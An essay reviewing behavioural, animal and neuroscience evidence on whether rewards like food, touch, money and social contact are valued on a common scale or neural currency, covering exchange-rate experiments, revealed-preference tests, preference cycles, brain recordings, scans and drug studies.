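Lehner, Balsters and colleagues (2017), in *Monetary, Food, and Social Rewards Induce Similar Pavlovian-to-Instrumental Transfer Effects*, measured how much effort people would make for different rewards. They showed 65 volunteers various sums of money, various amounts of chocolate and a picture of a smiling person with a thumb up. For each reward, the volunteers bid how many seconds, from 0 to 10, they would squeeze two handles at half their full strength.

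A computer then drew a number from 0 to 10. If it was no higher than the bid, the volunteer squeezed for that many seconds and won the reward. Otherwise, the volunteer did nothing and won nothing. Under this rule, people do best by bidding honestly. Suppose a piece of chocolate is worth 6 seconds of squeezing to Anna. If she bids 8, she may have to squeeze for 7 seconds, which is more than the chocolate is worth to her. If she bids 4, she may miss the chocolate when the computer draws 5, even though she would have squeezed for 5 seconds to get it.

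Lehner and colleagues used these bids to work out how much money and how much chocolate each person valued as highly as the smile. The volunteers then learned to associate abstract patterns with the three rewards. In a final task, they kept up a light squeeze for longer when they saw a pattern linked to any of the rewards than when they saw a neutral one. The kind of reward made no clear difference, as expected if people value all three on a common scale.

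However, this result comes from only 46 of the 65 volunteers. Lehner and colleagues excluded ten people because they could not match the rewards. Those ten may have had no stable exchange rate between a smile and chocolate, or their bids may have fallen outside the range on offer. A smile in a photograph is also a small reward, and people might price a real hug less readily.

People also trade mental work against pain. *eLife*'s summary of *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* reports that people sometimes chose pain over a round of a memory task. Their aversion to the task rose with the square of the memory load, while their aversion to pain rose linearly. Doubling the memory load would make the task about four times as aversive, so no fixed exchange rate between memory load and pain will fit. A sum can still fit if its term for mental work is nonlinear.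 However, the experiment measured aversion to doing a task, not the reward of finishing it.

### Whether the ratings add up

Two goods can have an exchange rate even if their values do not add. The physiologist Michel Cabanac tested for addition by asking people to rate two sensations separately, then letting them choose between combinations of the two on other days. He checked whether they chose the combinations with the highest total rating.

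In a review of his work, Cabanac (1991) describes an experiment in which people in swimsuits walked on a treadmill in a climatic chamber. They rated the pleasure or displeasure of the exercise and of the temperature at 25 combinations of slope (flat to 24 per cent) and temperature (5°C to 25°C). In later sessions, Cabanac and his colleague set either the slope or the temperature and let the participants choose the other. On a steep slope people chose cold air, and on the flat they chose lukewarm air. These choices fell in the region where the sum of the two ratings was highest.

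In another experiment, people climbed 300 metres on a treadmill and could adjust either its speed or its slope. Their choices followed the sum of their ratings of chest discomfort and leg discomfort.

These results fit the idea that people add rewards together, but they also fit simpler rules. The climbers kept their power output roughly constant, and the walkers in the cold chamber produced about as much heat as they needed to replace what they lost. Someone who just slowed down when hot and sped up when cold would make similar choices without adding rewards together. Cabanac takes the match between people's choices and their bodies' needs as a sign that pleasure guides people to what is good for them.

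His test with a video game gives a more exact prediction and involves two less closely related rewards. In one session, 12 people played the game for an hour and rated their enjoyment every five minutes. In another, they rated their discomfort as the room cooled from 25°C to 7°C. In a third, they played while the room cooled and could leave whenever they liked. If people add pleasure and displeasure, they should leave when the ratings from the first two sessions cancel out. The line that best fits their behaviour is:

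actual stay = 0.993 × predicted stay + 5.29 minutes

Someone whose ratings cancelled out after 20 minutes would therefore leave after about 25. The correlation between predicted and actual stays was 0.98, where 1 would mean the points fell exactly on a straight line. It is so high partly because stays ranged from around ten minutes to more than an hour, so errors of a few minutes were small by comparison.

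Cabanac explains the extra five minutes as the time people needed to make up their minds. The game may also have distracted them from the cold. In that case, the displeasure of the cold depended on whether they were playing, which an additive model does not allow. An experiment could test this by asking people to rate the cold while they play.

Even if ratings of enjoyment and discomfort perfectly predicted when people leave, that would be better evidence that the two share a common scale than that they are added together. An enjoyment rating of 30 would cancel a discomfort rating of 30 whether the true values were the ratings themselves or their squares, 900 and 900. People could also leave as soon as the cold bothered them more than the game pleased them, which requires comparing the two but not adding them.

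In *Money versus pain* (Cabanac, 1986), ten men sat against a wall without a chair, which soon makes the thighs hurt. In five sessions, Cabanac paid them for the time they held out, at rates from 0.2 to about 7.8 francs per 20 seconds. Each rate was 2.5 times the next lower rate, but each increase added roughly the same number of seconds. This suggests that the value of money flattens as the amount grows, much as the saturation curve assumes, although the curve here is logarithmic and never reaches a ceiling. Tired muscles may account for some of the flattening.

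Animals also accept discomfort for pleasure. Cabanac and a colleague kept rats in a warm shelter with unlimited ordinary food and put tastier food 16 metres away at -15°C. The rats repeatedly ran out for short meals and hurried back, and some got frostbite on their ears or tails. They ate up to half of that day's food in the cold. When the food in the cold was less tasty, they went out only once or twice, so the discomfort they accepted depended on how good the food was.

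### Sugar water and electrical stimulation

In *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation*, Conover and Shizgal (1994) tested whether rats compare and combine two rewards. A rat could touch one spout for a squirt of sugar water in the mouth, or another for a burst of electrical pulses to the hypothalamus. A tube drained the sugar water from the rat's stomach so that the rat did not get full.

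In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal and Conover (1996) describe one rat that chose sugar water when the burst of stimulation had few pulses and stimulation when it had many. The rat worked for bursts of 34 or 38 pulses when there was no sugar water, but gave them up when there was. It would not have done this if it simply took any stimulation above a certain strength. The rats that starved themselves for stimulation may not have been comparing it with food at all, but this rat was clearly comparing the two rewards, since it went back to the sugar water when the stimulation was weaker.

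Next, the rat chose between pulses alone and a package of sugar water plus 43 pulses. It had taken about 48 pulses to draw the rat away from sugar water alone, but it took about 68 with the package. The rat therefore valued the two rewards together more than the sugar water by itself. Shizgal's later chapter of the same title reports that five of six rats preferred a similar package to the pulses alone.

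Spurrett describes such rats as valuing a package at approximately the sum of its parts, but these numbers do not establish that. Adding 43 pulses to the sugar water raised the balance point by 20, whereas a sum would have raised it by 43 if every pulse were worth the same. But the value of a pulse varies. In Shizgal's model, the reward rises steeply with the strength of stimulation and then levels off, so 20 extra pulses on the steep part could be worth as much as the first 43. Depending on the exact shape of that curve, the package could be worth the sum of its parts, or more or less than the sum. To test whether the rewards add, the researchers would need to use several amounts of each and apply Luce and Tukey's cancellation test.

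Changes in the rats' needs altered the value of the tastes but hardly affected the value of the stimulation. When Conover and Shizgal used a drug to make rats short of salt, the rats gave up stimulation for salty water, which they did not do when they had enough salt. In other sessions, the stomach tube was closed and the rats drank about 30 millilitres of sugar water in half an hour. By the end, the rat that had preferred the package no longer did, and two others preferred the stimulation alone.

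Shizgal and Conover infer that the brain adjusts each taste for the body's needs before it combines tastes with stimulation. If it adjusted only the combined total, hunger would make salty water more attractive too. This order matches the formula in *Reward Bases*, which weights each kind of reward by need and then adds them. It also complicates one explanation of the starving rats' behaviour, that hunger made the stimulation itself more rewarding. Fullness barely reduced how rewarding stimulation was for Conover and Shizgal's rats, though the effect may depend on exactly where the electrode sits.

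### Looking for contradictions in a shopper's choices

Economists can check whether choices are consistent without asking for ratings. They change prices and budgets and look for purchases that contradict each other. Suppose a monkey has 12 tokens a day to spend on pieces of apple and cubes of jelly:

| | Price of apple | Price of jelly | The monkey buys | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
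| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 apple, 5 jelly | 9 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 5 apple, 2 jelly | 9 |

On each day, the monkey could have bought the other day's food and had three tokens left over. Judging by Monday's choice, it seems to prefer Monday's food, but judging by Tuesday's, it seems to prefer Tuesday's. If it always wants more food, no utility function can explain both choices.

The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a shopper's purchases show, directly or through a chain of other purchases, that A is at least as good as B, the shopper must never buy B when A would have cost less. The economist Hal Varian showed in 1982 that choices obey this rule exactly when they could have been produced by a well-behaved utility function that rises as the shopper gets more.

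A monkey can pass a consistency test by luck. It has seven ways to spend exactly 12 tokens at Monday's prices and seven at Tuesday's. If it picked at random each day, its choices would contradict each other in only 8 of the 49 possible pairs, or 16 per cent. Passing a test with only a few budgets is therefore weak evidence of consistency, and researchers need to report how often a random chooser would have failed.

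In the 1970s, John Kagel and colleagues gave rats and pigeons a limited number of lever presses to divide between different rewards. They changed how many presses each reward required, then adjusted the total so that the animal could still just obtain the combination it had chosen before. A consistent animal should not choose more of a reward that now requires relatively more presses. According to Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, the animals' choices largely satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a standard test of consistency. Maximising utility also explained the choices better than the main rival theory, in which animals divide their effort in proportion to the rewards they receive.

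Chen and colleagues taught six capuchin monkeys to trade metal discs for food. When prices or budgets changed, the monkeys adjusted their purchases in ways consistent with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). They had plenty of ordinary food outside the experiment, so they were choosing between treats rather than meeting an urgent need. In a later experiment, *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, none of seven capuchins clearly preferred either of two brands at first. Once one brand became cheaper, six chose it at least 94 per cent of the time and the seventh chose it 70 per cent.

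Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, measured exchange rates more precisely. Two macaques chose between options that each combined two drinks, such as a little blackcurrant juice with a lot of grape juice. The researchers varied the amount of one drink until the monkey chose both options equally often, and found 921 such points over several months. One monkey would trade about two units of blackcurrant juice for one of grape juice, but it traded blackcurrant and strawberry roughly one for one. The curves through points of equal worth did not cross, and a monkey that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Their preferences also stayed the same when the number of options changed.

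For the four main pairs of drinks, these curves were nearly straight. A straight line means the exchange rate stays the same however much of each drink the monkey already has, as in a sum with fixed weights and no saturation. Slightly curved lines fitted better, so even with two juices the weights were not quite constant. The monkeys got small amounts at a time, which may have limited saturation.

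People behave similarly. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which children aged 7 to 11 rarely violated GARP. In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, which used the same method as for the macaques, people chose between pairs of milkshakes that differed in fat and sugar. Like the monkeys, they did not choose the same way every time, so how often they chose a pair showed their preference.

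Gambles are a harder test of consistency. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, found that macaques met the continuity axiom, which rules out lexical priority between the rewards in the experiment. Compliance with the independence axiom was weaker. In *Risky choice*, three macaques seldom reversed a preference when the researchers changed the gambles in ways that should make no difference under the axiom, but the strength of their preferences often changed. For example, a monkey might go from choosing one gamble 80 per cent of the time to 60 per cent. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, found that people and monkeys made comparable choices on such tests.

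The monkeys seem to have given probabilities the wrong weight, for instance by treating a small chance as larger than it was. Their choices can be explained by assigning each gamble a single number, but that number is not the expected reward that Sutton's hypothesis requires. Bowling and colleagues could reply, as they do for people, that the monkeys had consistent goals but pursued them badly.

If someone's choices pass a budget test, some utility function fits them, but that function need not be a sum. Anna would pass, even though she values dinner more when she has company.

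Most of these tests also compare one food with another. Apple and jelly differ far less than a hug and a finished task, and an animal could compare two juices by sweetness alone. Researchers could run the same test on people with a wider range of goods. They might give tokens to hungry people who have spent the day alone, let them buy snacks, minutes on the phone to a friend, and undisturbed time to finish a puzzle, and then change the prices. If people cannot compare these goods, they should choose inconsistently more often than they do with three kinds of snack.

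### Preferences that run in circles

The psychologist Amos Tversky produced the best-known cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. Some people ignored the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize. They took the better odds when choosing between the first and last gambles, because that difference in probability was too large to ignore. They therefore preferred each gamble to the next, but the last to the first. Tversky had picked these people because they showed signs of the pattern in an earlier session, so his results do not show how common it is.

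Animals' choices sometimes form cycles too. In 2001, the biologist Thomas Waite offered grey jays raisins inside a tube. The jays preferred one raisin near the entrance to two further in, and two to three that were further in still, but they did not prefer one to three. In 1994, Sharoni Shafir had found cycles in some honeybees' choices between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. Both tests made the animals weigh food against effort or danger, so they are closer to a choice between different kinds of good than a test with two juices is.

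Shafir, Waite and Brian Smith reported in 2002 that bees and jays also changed their preference between two options when a decoy was added, which is an extra option clearly worse than one of the original two. Anna's preference changed in the same way when her cousin invited her to a reunion she did not want to attend.

Changing needs may explain some of these results. An animal has to learn about a decoy by sampling it, so it may end up hungrier or fuller than it was without the decoy. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik showed in 2004 that a decoy's effect on starlings appeared or disappeared depending on whether the birds' energy reserves differed between the tests. If a bird's preference changes because it is hungrier, the thermostat model can explain the change without assuming that the bird chooses inconsistently.

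Hunger is less likely to explain a bias that Chen and colleagues found in the capuchins that had passed the budget test. The monkeys could trade with an experimenter who showed a small amount of food and sometimes added a bonus, or with one who showed a larger amount and sometimes took some away. Both experimenters gave the same amounts of food equally often, but the monkeys strongly preferred the one who gave bonuses. A reward that depends only on the food received can't explain this preference. It would need another term comparing the food with what the monkey expected, like the one in Gershman's formula.

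The macaques may have been more consistent than the jays because they had months of practice with the same drinks. *Risky choice* suggests that long experience also explains why its monkeys so rarely reversed their preferences. People often choose between goods they have never compared before, so these experiments may overstate how consistent people's everyday choices are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that researchers had often mistaken changing preferences for circular ones. If a person's ranking of A, B and C changes from moment to moment but never contains a cycle, it can agree at any moment with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". The frequencies of these three choices can therefore add up to at most 200 per cent. If someone makes each choice 60 per cent of the time, the total is 180 per cent, so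 changing rankings could explain the apparent cycle. They could not explain it if each figure were 80 per cent, because the total would be 240 per cent. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested people on gambles like Tversky's, changing rankings could account for nearly all of their choices.

This makes true cycles look rare, but it does not show that people have one stable scale. In the earlier example, a person chooses between an evening with a friend, a meal or work. If only company matters, her order is friend, meal, work. If only food matters, it is meal, work, friend, and if only progress matters, it is work, friend, meal. If each concern is the only one that matters on a third of evenings, she will choose the friend over the meal, the meal over work, and work over the friend, each on two thirds of evenings. These shares add up to exactly 200 per cent, so she passes the test even though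 her usual choices form a cycle.

Walasek and Brown would say that her covering value changes from one evening to the next, while a defender of the thermostat model would say that her weights change. To test these explanations, researchers would have to record how hungry, lonely or behind with her work she is before each choice, and check whether that predicts which of the three rankings she follows.

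## Whether the brain carries one signal for all rewards

Researchers cannot tell from consistent choices alone how the brain makes them. For example, a monkey can learn to press the best lever without storing what any lever is worth. To find out whether the brain uses one signal for hugs, food and finished tasks, researchers record from single neurons, scan people while they choose, block the chemicals that carry messages between neurons, and study how damage to a brain region affects choice.

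A common currency and a common scale would produce different patterns of brain activity. Suppose a hug and a sandwich are worth the same to Anna. If her brain uses a common currency, some neurons respond equally to both, so their activity doesn't reveal which one she is about to get. If it uses only a common scale, one group of neurons responds to the hug and another responds equally strongly to the sandwich.

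### Neurons that follow worth

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded the activity of neurons in monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts. They used each monkey's choices to work out its exchange rate between the juices, then looked for neurons whose activity tracked the juices' value.

*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes three groups of neurons found in such experiments. Offer value cells follow the worth of one of the juices on offer, chosen value cells follow the worth of whatever the monkey chooses, and chosen juice cells show which juice that is. If a drop of juice A is worth three drops of juice B, and worth is measured in drops of B, idealised cells would respond like this:

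| Offer | Choice | Offer value cell for A | Offer value cell for B | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 2 B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | on |
| 2 A or 3 B | A | 6 | 3 | 6 | on |
| 1 A or 6 B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | off |

The chosen value cell responds equally in the last two rows, although the monkey gets juice A in one and juice B in the other, as a common currency predicts. The offer value cells each follow only one juice, so they preserve the information about reward type that Rolls thinks an animal needs.

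The chosen value cells can't supply the input to the decision, because their activity depends on what the monkey chooses. Their signal, which looks the most like a common currency, may therefore help the monkey learn by letting it compare what it chose with what it got. The choice could rely on labelled signals that share a scale. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other. When the second appeared, many neurons responded to the difference in value between them. Subtracting one value from another requires a common scale, but the brain can do it without discarding the labels.

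The signals also seem not to depend on which other reward is available. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, found that neurons represented the value of a juice in the same way whichever other juice the monkey was offered. However, Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009 that these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. The same increase in value changes their activity less when the range is wide, much as the invitation to a family reunion made each hug count for less in Anna's normalised scores.

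In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves of Revealed Preference Theory*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) offered monkeys options that each combined two juices. Some orbitofrontal neurons responded equally to different combinations that the monkey liked equally, while others responded to the separate juices. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to encode both a single value for the whole option and which juices it contains.

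### Dopamine and different kinds of reward

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014) found that these responses follow a monkey's preferences even when the rewards are as different as juice and banana. Most of their evidence came from two monkeys that chose between juices and between levels of risk, with 77 neurons in the analysis. As Millidge and colleagues point out, the comparison of juice with banana used only one monkey and 19 neurons.

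Dopamine responses also change when the same reward becomes worth more or less to the animal. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys to bid for juice under rules that made it best to bid what the juice was worth to them. A monkey's bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and its dopamine responses varied with them.

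Millidge and colleagues' model learns a separate value for each kind of reward, and it predicts that individual dopamine neurons will respond more strongly to some kinds than to others. To test this, they reanalysed the juice and banana data. They found that the neurons' responses tracked the value of the reward, but that some neurons responded more to food and others more to drink.

Both findings can be true. Suppose banana and juice are each worth 5 to the monkey. One neuron responds with 6 to the banana and 4 to the juice, and another does the reverse. The average response to each reward is 5, as a common currency predicts, but a brain region that received the two signals separately could still distinguish banana from juice. With only 19 neurons from one monkey, it is hard to know how much neurons' responses differ between equally valued rewards.

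Hamidi and Deacon cite two newer studies as evidence against a single signal. One is a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues, which proposes that different dopamine neurons signal prediction errors about different features of an animal's situation. This is weaker evidence for separate rewards than it sounds, because all the neurons in the model receive the same reward. They compare it with different parts of the animal's prediction, so one neuron's signal may depend on where the animal is and another's on what it sees. These differences come from the predictions and would arise even if juice were the only reward.

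The other study, by Weber and colleagues (2025), is more relevant. Hamidi and Deacon cite it as finding that several independent pathways carry reward signals from inside the body to the dopamine system. Separate pathways rule out a single source of reward, but they could still feed into a shared signal.

### Overlap in brain scans

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. In *Where our brain computes value* (2009), people in a scanner made real decisions about buying food, other goods and gambles. Activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed how much they valued the items in all three categories. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, combined the results of many studies and concluded that the main area that represents the value of different rewards on a common scale is in this region.

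Social rewards activate some of the same brain areas. *The neurobiology of rewards and values in social decision making* (Ruff and Fehr, 2014) describes a study in which people looked at more and less attractive faces. The more their orbitofrontal activity rose for the attractive faces, the more they were willing to pay to see such faces. Other studies in the review found that the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives dopamine, responded when people won money and when they learned that someone liked them.

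Grabenhorst, Rolls and colleagues came closer to comparing food with touch in 2010, when they scanned people who had a taste in the mouth or warmth on the hand and asked them how pleasant it was. In part of the ventral prefrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, activity rose with pleasantness for both. Tastes and warmth that people rated equally pleasant also produced about the same activity. Grabenhorst and Rolls argue in *Value, pleasure and choice in the ventral prefrontal cortex* that the brain puts expected rewards, outcomes and pleasure on a common scale, and that a neighbouring area then turns these signals into a choice.

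This is good evidence for a common scale, although pleasantness ratings are not choices. Nobody had to give up warmth for taste.

### One signal for two milkshakes

In *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021) gave 24 people combinations of two milkshakes, one fatty and one sugary. They used people's choices to establish which combinations were worth the same before they looked at brain activity.

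Before entering the scanner, each person chose repeatedly between a fixed amount of sugary milkshake and a combination of the sugary and fatty ones. Seak and colleagues varied the sugary part of the combination to estimate when the person would choose each option half the time, the same test of equal worth that researchers had used with macaques. After 504 choices, they had three sets of five combinations for each person. Combinations within a set were equally good, and the sets had low, medium and high worth.

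In the scanner, people saw each of their 15 combinations 24 times, one combination at a time. Half the time, they then bid up to 20 pence for it. The bids rose from the low set to the high one but did not depend on the mixture within a set, which suggests that the earlier choices had measured worth correctly.

Suppose Anna values a millilitre of either milkshake equally. Three of her combinations would then separate a signal for worth from a signal for one ingredient:

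| Fatty | Sugary | Signal for worth | Signal for the sugary milkshake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ml | 5 ml | 5 | 5 |
| 2 ml | 3 ml | 5 | 3 |
| 4 ml | 4 ml | 8 | 4 |

A signal for worth should be the same in the top two rows, and higher in the bottom row than in the top row, even though the bottom row has less sugary milkshake.

Activity in the striatum, the midbrain and the orbitofrontal cortex met the first requirement because it rose with worth but did not change reliably with the mixture. The striatum and orbitofrontal cortex also responded more to the preferred combination when it contained less of one milkshake. The evidence for this response in the midbrain was weaker.

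A single number for two ingredients would explain these results. However, Seak and colleagues excluded places where activity changed reliably with the mixture from their search, so the lack of change is partly a result of their method. They did then check each person's responses in regions located using only the other participants, but with 24 people, the scan could easily have missed a small difference. Several other regions, mostly in the cortex, responded differently to equally good mixtures, so the brain still carried information about the ingredients.

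### What overlap cannot show

Even if a hug and a meal activated the same spot on a brain scan, different neurons might be responding. The smallest unit in the milkshake scans was a 3 by 3 by 2 millimetre block of brain, and Rolls notes that a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons at a time.

Suppose two such blocks each have 20,000 neurons. In the first, every neuron responds to hugs and to meals with a strength of 1. In the second, 10,000 neurons respond only to hugs and 10,000 only to meals, each with a strength of 2. A hug or a meal produces a total response of 20,000 in either block, so the scanner can't distinguish the blocks, although only the first contains a common currency.

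Ruff and Fehr describe the same two possibilities for social and non-social rewards. If a single circuit handles both, its activity should be the same for equally good rewards, but it should communicate with different regions depending on the kind of reward. If each has its own circuit, the patterns of activity should differ, but the circuits may lie side by side, so overlap in the brain areas that respond to the two kinds of reward fits both accounts.

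Patterns of activity within a brain region can reveal more than the region's average activity. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* (Matyjek, Meliss and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which money and praise both activated the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. Wake and Izuma later reanalysed the scans with a program that learned how much each small block of the region helped to identify a reward. The blocks that helped to identify money were only slightly more likely than others to help identify praise. This suggests that some neurons respond to both rewards and others to only one.

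A better test would be to train a program to estimate the worth of meals from brain activity, then use it to rank hugs. If it ranked them correctly, that would be evidence of a shared code. Tomova and colleagues ran a similar test with a program trained on hungry people's brain activity, but they used it to tell social pictures from pictures of flowers, not to rank them by worth.

Even a high score might reflect attention rather than reward, since people pay more attention to things they want. Including unpleasant events would help separate the two. A burnt tongue attracts attention but has a negative reward, so a signal for attention should rise while a signal for reward should fall.

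Differences between scans are also hard to interpret. Matyjek and colleagues point out that researchers often compare a smile with money. A smile is immediate and lasts only while the person sees it, but participants usually collect their money after the experiment and can keep it. Any difference in brain activity could therefore come from the delay rather than from one reward being social. They suggest comparing smiles with pleasant smells, which are also immediate and can't be kept. Ruff and Fehr note that few studies vary the size of both rewards, so one may produce more activity just because people value it more.

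To show that the brain uses the same signal for two rewards, researchers would ideally record from single neurons while an animal receives both. A neuron that responds to touch and food might be signalling only that the animal is excited, so the researchers would then change the activity of the neurons they recorded and see whether the animal's choices of both rewards change.

### Separate neurons for company and food

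Jennings and colleagues (2019) recorded from individual neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice while the mice consumed food rewards or met other mice. Distinct groups of neurons responded to feeding and to social contact. A scan that measures activity in large blocks of tissue might have shown a single active region.

The researchers then used light to switch on individually chosen neurons. Switching on feeding neurons made the mice consume more, switching on social neurons made them consume less, and switching on neurons that had responded to neither reward had no effect. The social neurons therefore didn't just add to a general signal that something good was available, because such a signal should not have reduced feeding.

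This is strong evidence for labels, and it also shows how separate rewards can affect the same decision. The social neurons hold back feeding, so a mouse could leave its food for company without converting both rewards to a common scale. But for the choice to depend on how hungry or lonely the mouse is, the strength of activity in one group of neurons has to offset the strength of activity in the other, and a common scale could work in the same way.

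Hunger and thirst also compete for control of behaviour. Richman and colleagues (2023) let hungry and thirsty mice choose between food and water at equal distances. In a simple drive model, a mouse always takes whichever reward reduces its drive more, so it should alternate between food and water once the two needs are about equal. The mice instead took several rewards of one kind in a row and then switched at unpredictable moments.

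Recordings from many brain regions in mice showed a lasting pattern of activity that reflected the animal's current goal and helped predict its next choice. Richman and colleagues modelled this goal as a ball that moves randomly in a landscape with one valley for food and another for water. As thirst grows, the water valley deepens, so the ball is more likely to roll into it and stay there.

A penalty for switching could also make a mouse take several drinks in a row. But with a fixed penalty and no noise, the mouse should switch whenever its hunger exceeds its thirst by a certain amount, and the mice were less predictable than that. In the landscape model, as with Walasek and Brown's covering values, one need guides behaviour at a time. The model differs because both needs shape the same landscape, so hunger and thirst still jointly affect what the mouse does next.

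### Blocking dopamine and opioids

Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards*, compared touch with food directly. They gave 131 healthy volunteers one of three pills. Forty-two took amisulpride, which blocks some of the brain's dopamine receptors; 44 took naltrexone, which blocks receptors for the body's own opioids; and 45 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which pill.

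The food was sweet milk with different amounts of chocolate flavour. The touch was a gentle stroke on the forearm at different speeds, from an experimenter of the same sex. Each volunteer first ranked three versions of each reward. In the main task, a screen showed which of their two favourite versions they could win. The volunteer rated how much they wanted it and squeezed a handle, with a harder squeeze giving a better chance of getting it. Anyone who missed it got the version they liked least. All volunteers then rated how much they liked what they got. Sensors on the face measured tiny movements of the muscles for frowning and smiling.

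The average squeezes, where 100 is the strongest a person could manage, were:

| | Placebo | Dopamine blocker | Opioid blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Touch | 76.1 | 78.3 | 73.8 |

Both drugs reduced the effort people made to get food, but neither reliably changed the effort they made to get touch. If dopamine carried one signal that made people work for every reward, blocking dopamine should have reduced effort for both.

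Facial expressions showed a similar difference. While they waited to squeeze for food, people on either drug frowned more than people on the placebo, but the drugs had no such effect before touch. Korb and colleagues caution that this might be because facial responses to food were stronger to begin with. A similar doubt applies to the squeezes, because people on the placebo worked slightly harder for food than for touch, which left more room for the drugs to reduce effort for food.

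The results differed once people received the reward. People on the placebo smiled more at rewards they liked more, while those on the opioid blocker smiled less at them. This effect did not depend on whether the reward was food or touch. It is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.09), although a second type of analysis supported it. If the effect is real, enjoying touch and enjoying food involve some of the same brain chemistry, even if the chemistry involved in working for them differs.

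Neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. Someone could therefore report wanting chocolate milk as much as ever but squeeze less hard for it. This makes it harder to argue that a single signal lies behind every measure of reward, although the rating scale may have been too coarse to show a small change.

Dopamine neurons respond to juice and banana, and blocking dopamine reduced effort for food. Opioids seem to matter for food and perhaps for touch. These findings don't fit the popular idea that each reward has its own chemical, with oxytocin for touch and dopamine for finished tasks. Korb and colleagues suggest that touch may depend on oxytocin and serotonin as well as dopamine and opioids, but they did not test oxytocin or serotonin. They point to studies in which MDMA (ecstasy), which acts on serotonin, dopamine and possibly oxytocin, made touch more pleasant.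 MDMA affects too many systems to show which of them was responsible.

The questioner on LessWrong was right that different rewards can involve different chemicals, but the mixtures seem to overlap. The chemical differences also don't settle whether touch and food can be modelled as one reward with weighted parts, because the two could depend on different chemicals at an early stage and still affect the same neurons later.

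### Damage and disruption

Recordings and scans can't show whether the brain uses a signal to choose, because activity may track an option's value without affecting the choice. Camille and colleagues (2011) therefore studied people with damage to the ventromedial part of the frontal lobes. In a budget test, these patients were more likely than people without such damage to violate GARP, a rule for consistent choices.

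Damage to this region made the patients' choices less consistent, so the region helps people to choose consistently. It need not contain a common currency, because the damage could have had this effect by making it harder for the patients to remember earlier choices, stick to a goal or pay attention to both parts of an option. The patients could still choose, so other parts of the brain must be able to settle a choice.

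Experiments on animals can separate these explanations more precisely. Suppose a monkey values one drop of juice A as much as three drops of juice B. If a disturbance changes how much the monkey values the juices, this exchange rate will change, perhaps to one for four. If the disturbance affects only the comparison, the rate will stay at one for three, but the monkey will choose the worse offer more often. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison without changing the values of the offers. It also cites evidence that the activity of offer value cells affects monkeys' choices.

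In mice, a stronger disturbance also changed the exchange rate between juices, meaning how much of one makes up for another. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to silence part of the orbitofrontal cortex while the animals chose between juices. The exchange rate changed erratically, and the choices became more variable. A general problem with attention or movement alone should have made the choices more random without changing the exchange rate. The erratic changes suggest that the silenced area helps to set that rate.

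Disrupting offer value cells doesn't show whether the brain uses a common currency or separate labels, because cells with separate labels could also set such an exchange rate. The rate was also only between two juices. To find out whether the same area sets the rate between food and company, researchers would have to silence it while a mouse chooses between a drink and a familiar companion.

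## Whether the different feelings do work that a number cannot

A recording from a mouse's brain can show whether the mouse is about to choose a drink or a companion, but not what either feels like to the mouse. A number could express how pleasant a hug, a meal or a finished task is, but the three also differ in kind. The questioner's last question on LessWrong was whether this difference has any effect that a weighted sum would leave out.

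### What pleasures have in common

Philosophers have long struggled to say what all pleasures share, a difficulty they call the heterogeneity problem. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, quotes Socrates, who thought only a fool would say that a fool's pleasure in his opinions is like a wise man's pleasure in his wisdom. Fred Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, rejects the idea of a special feeling common to all pleasures, writing that "there simply is no such feeling". Elsewhere he compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cold, wet pleasure of a beer on a hot day.

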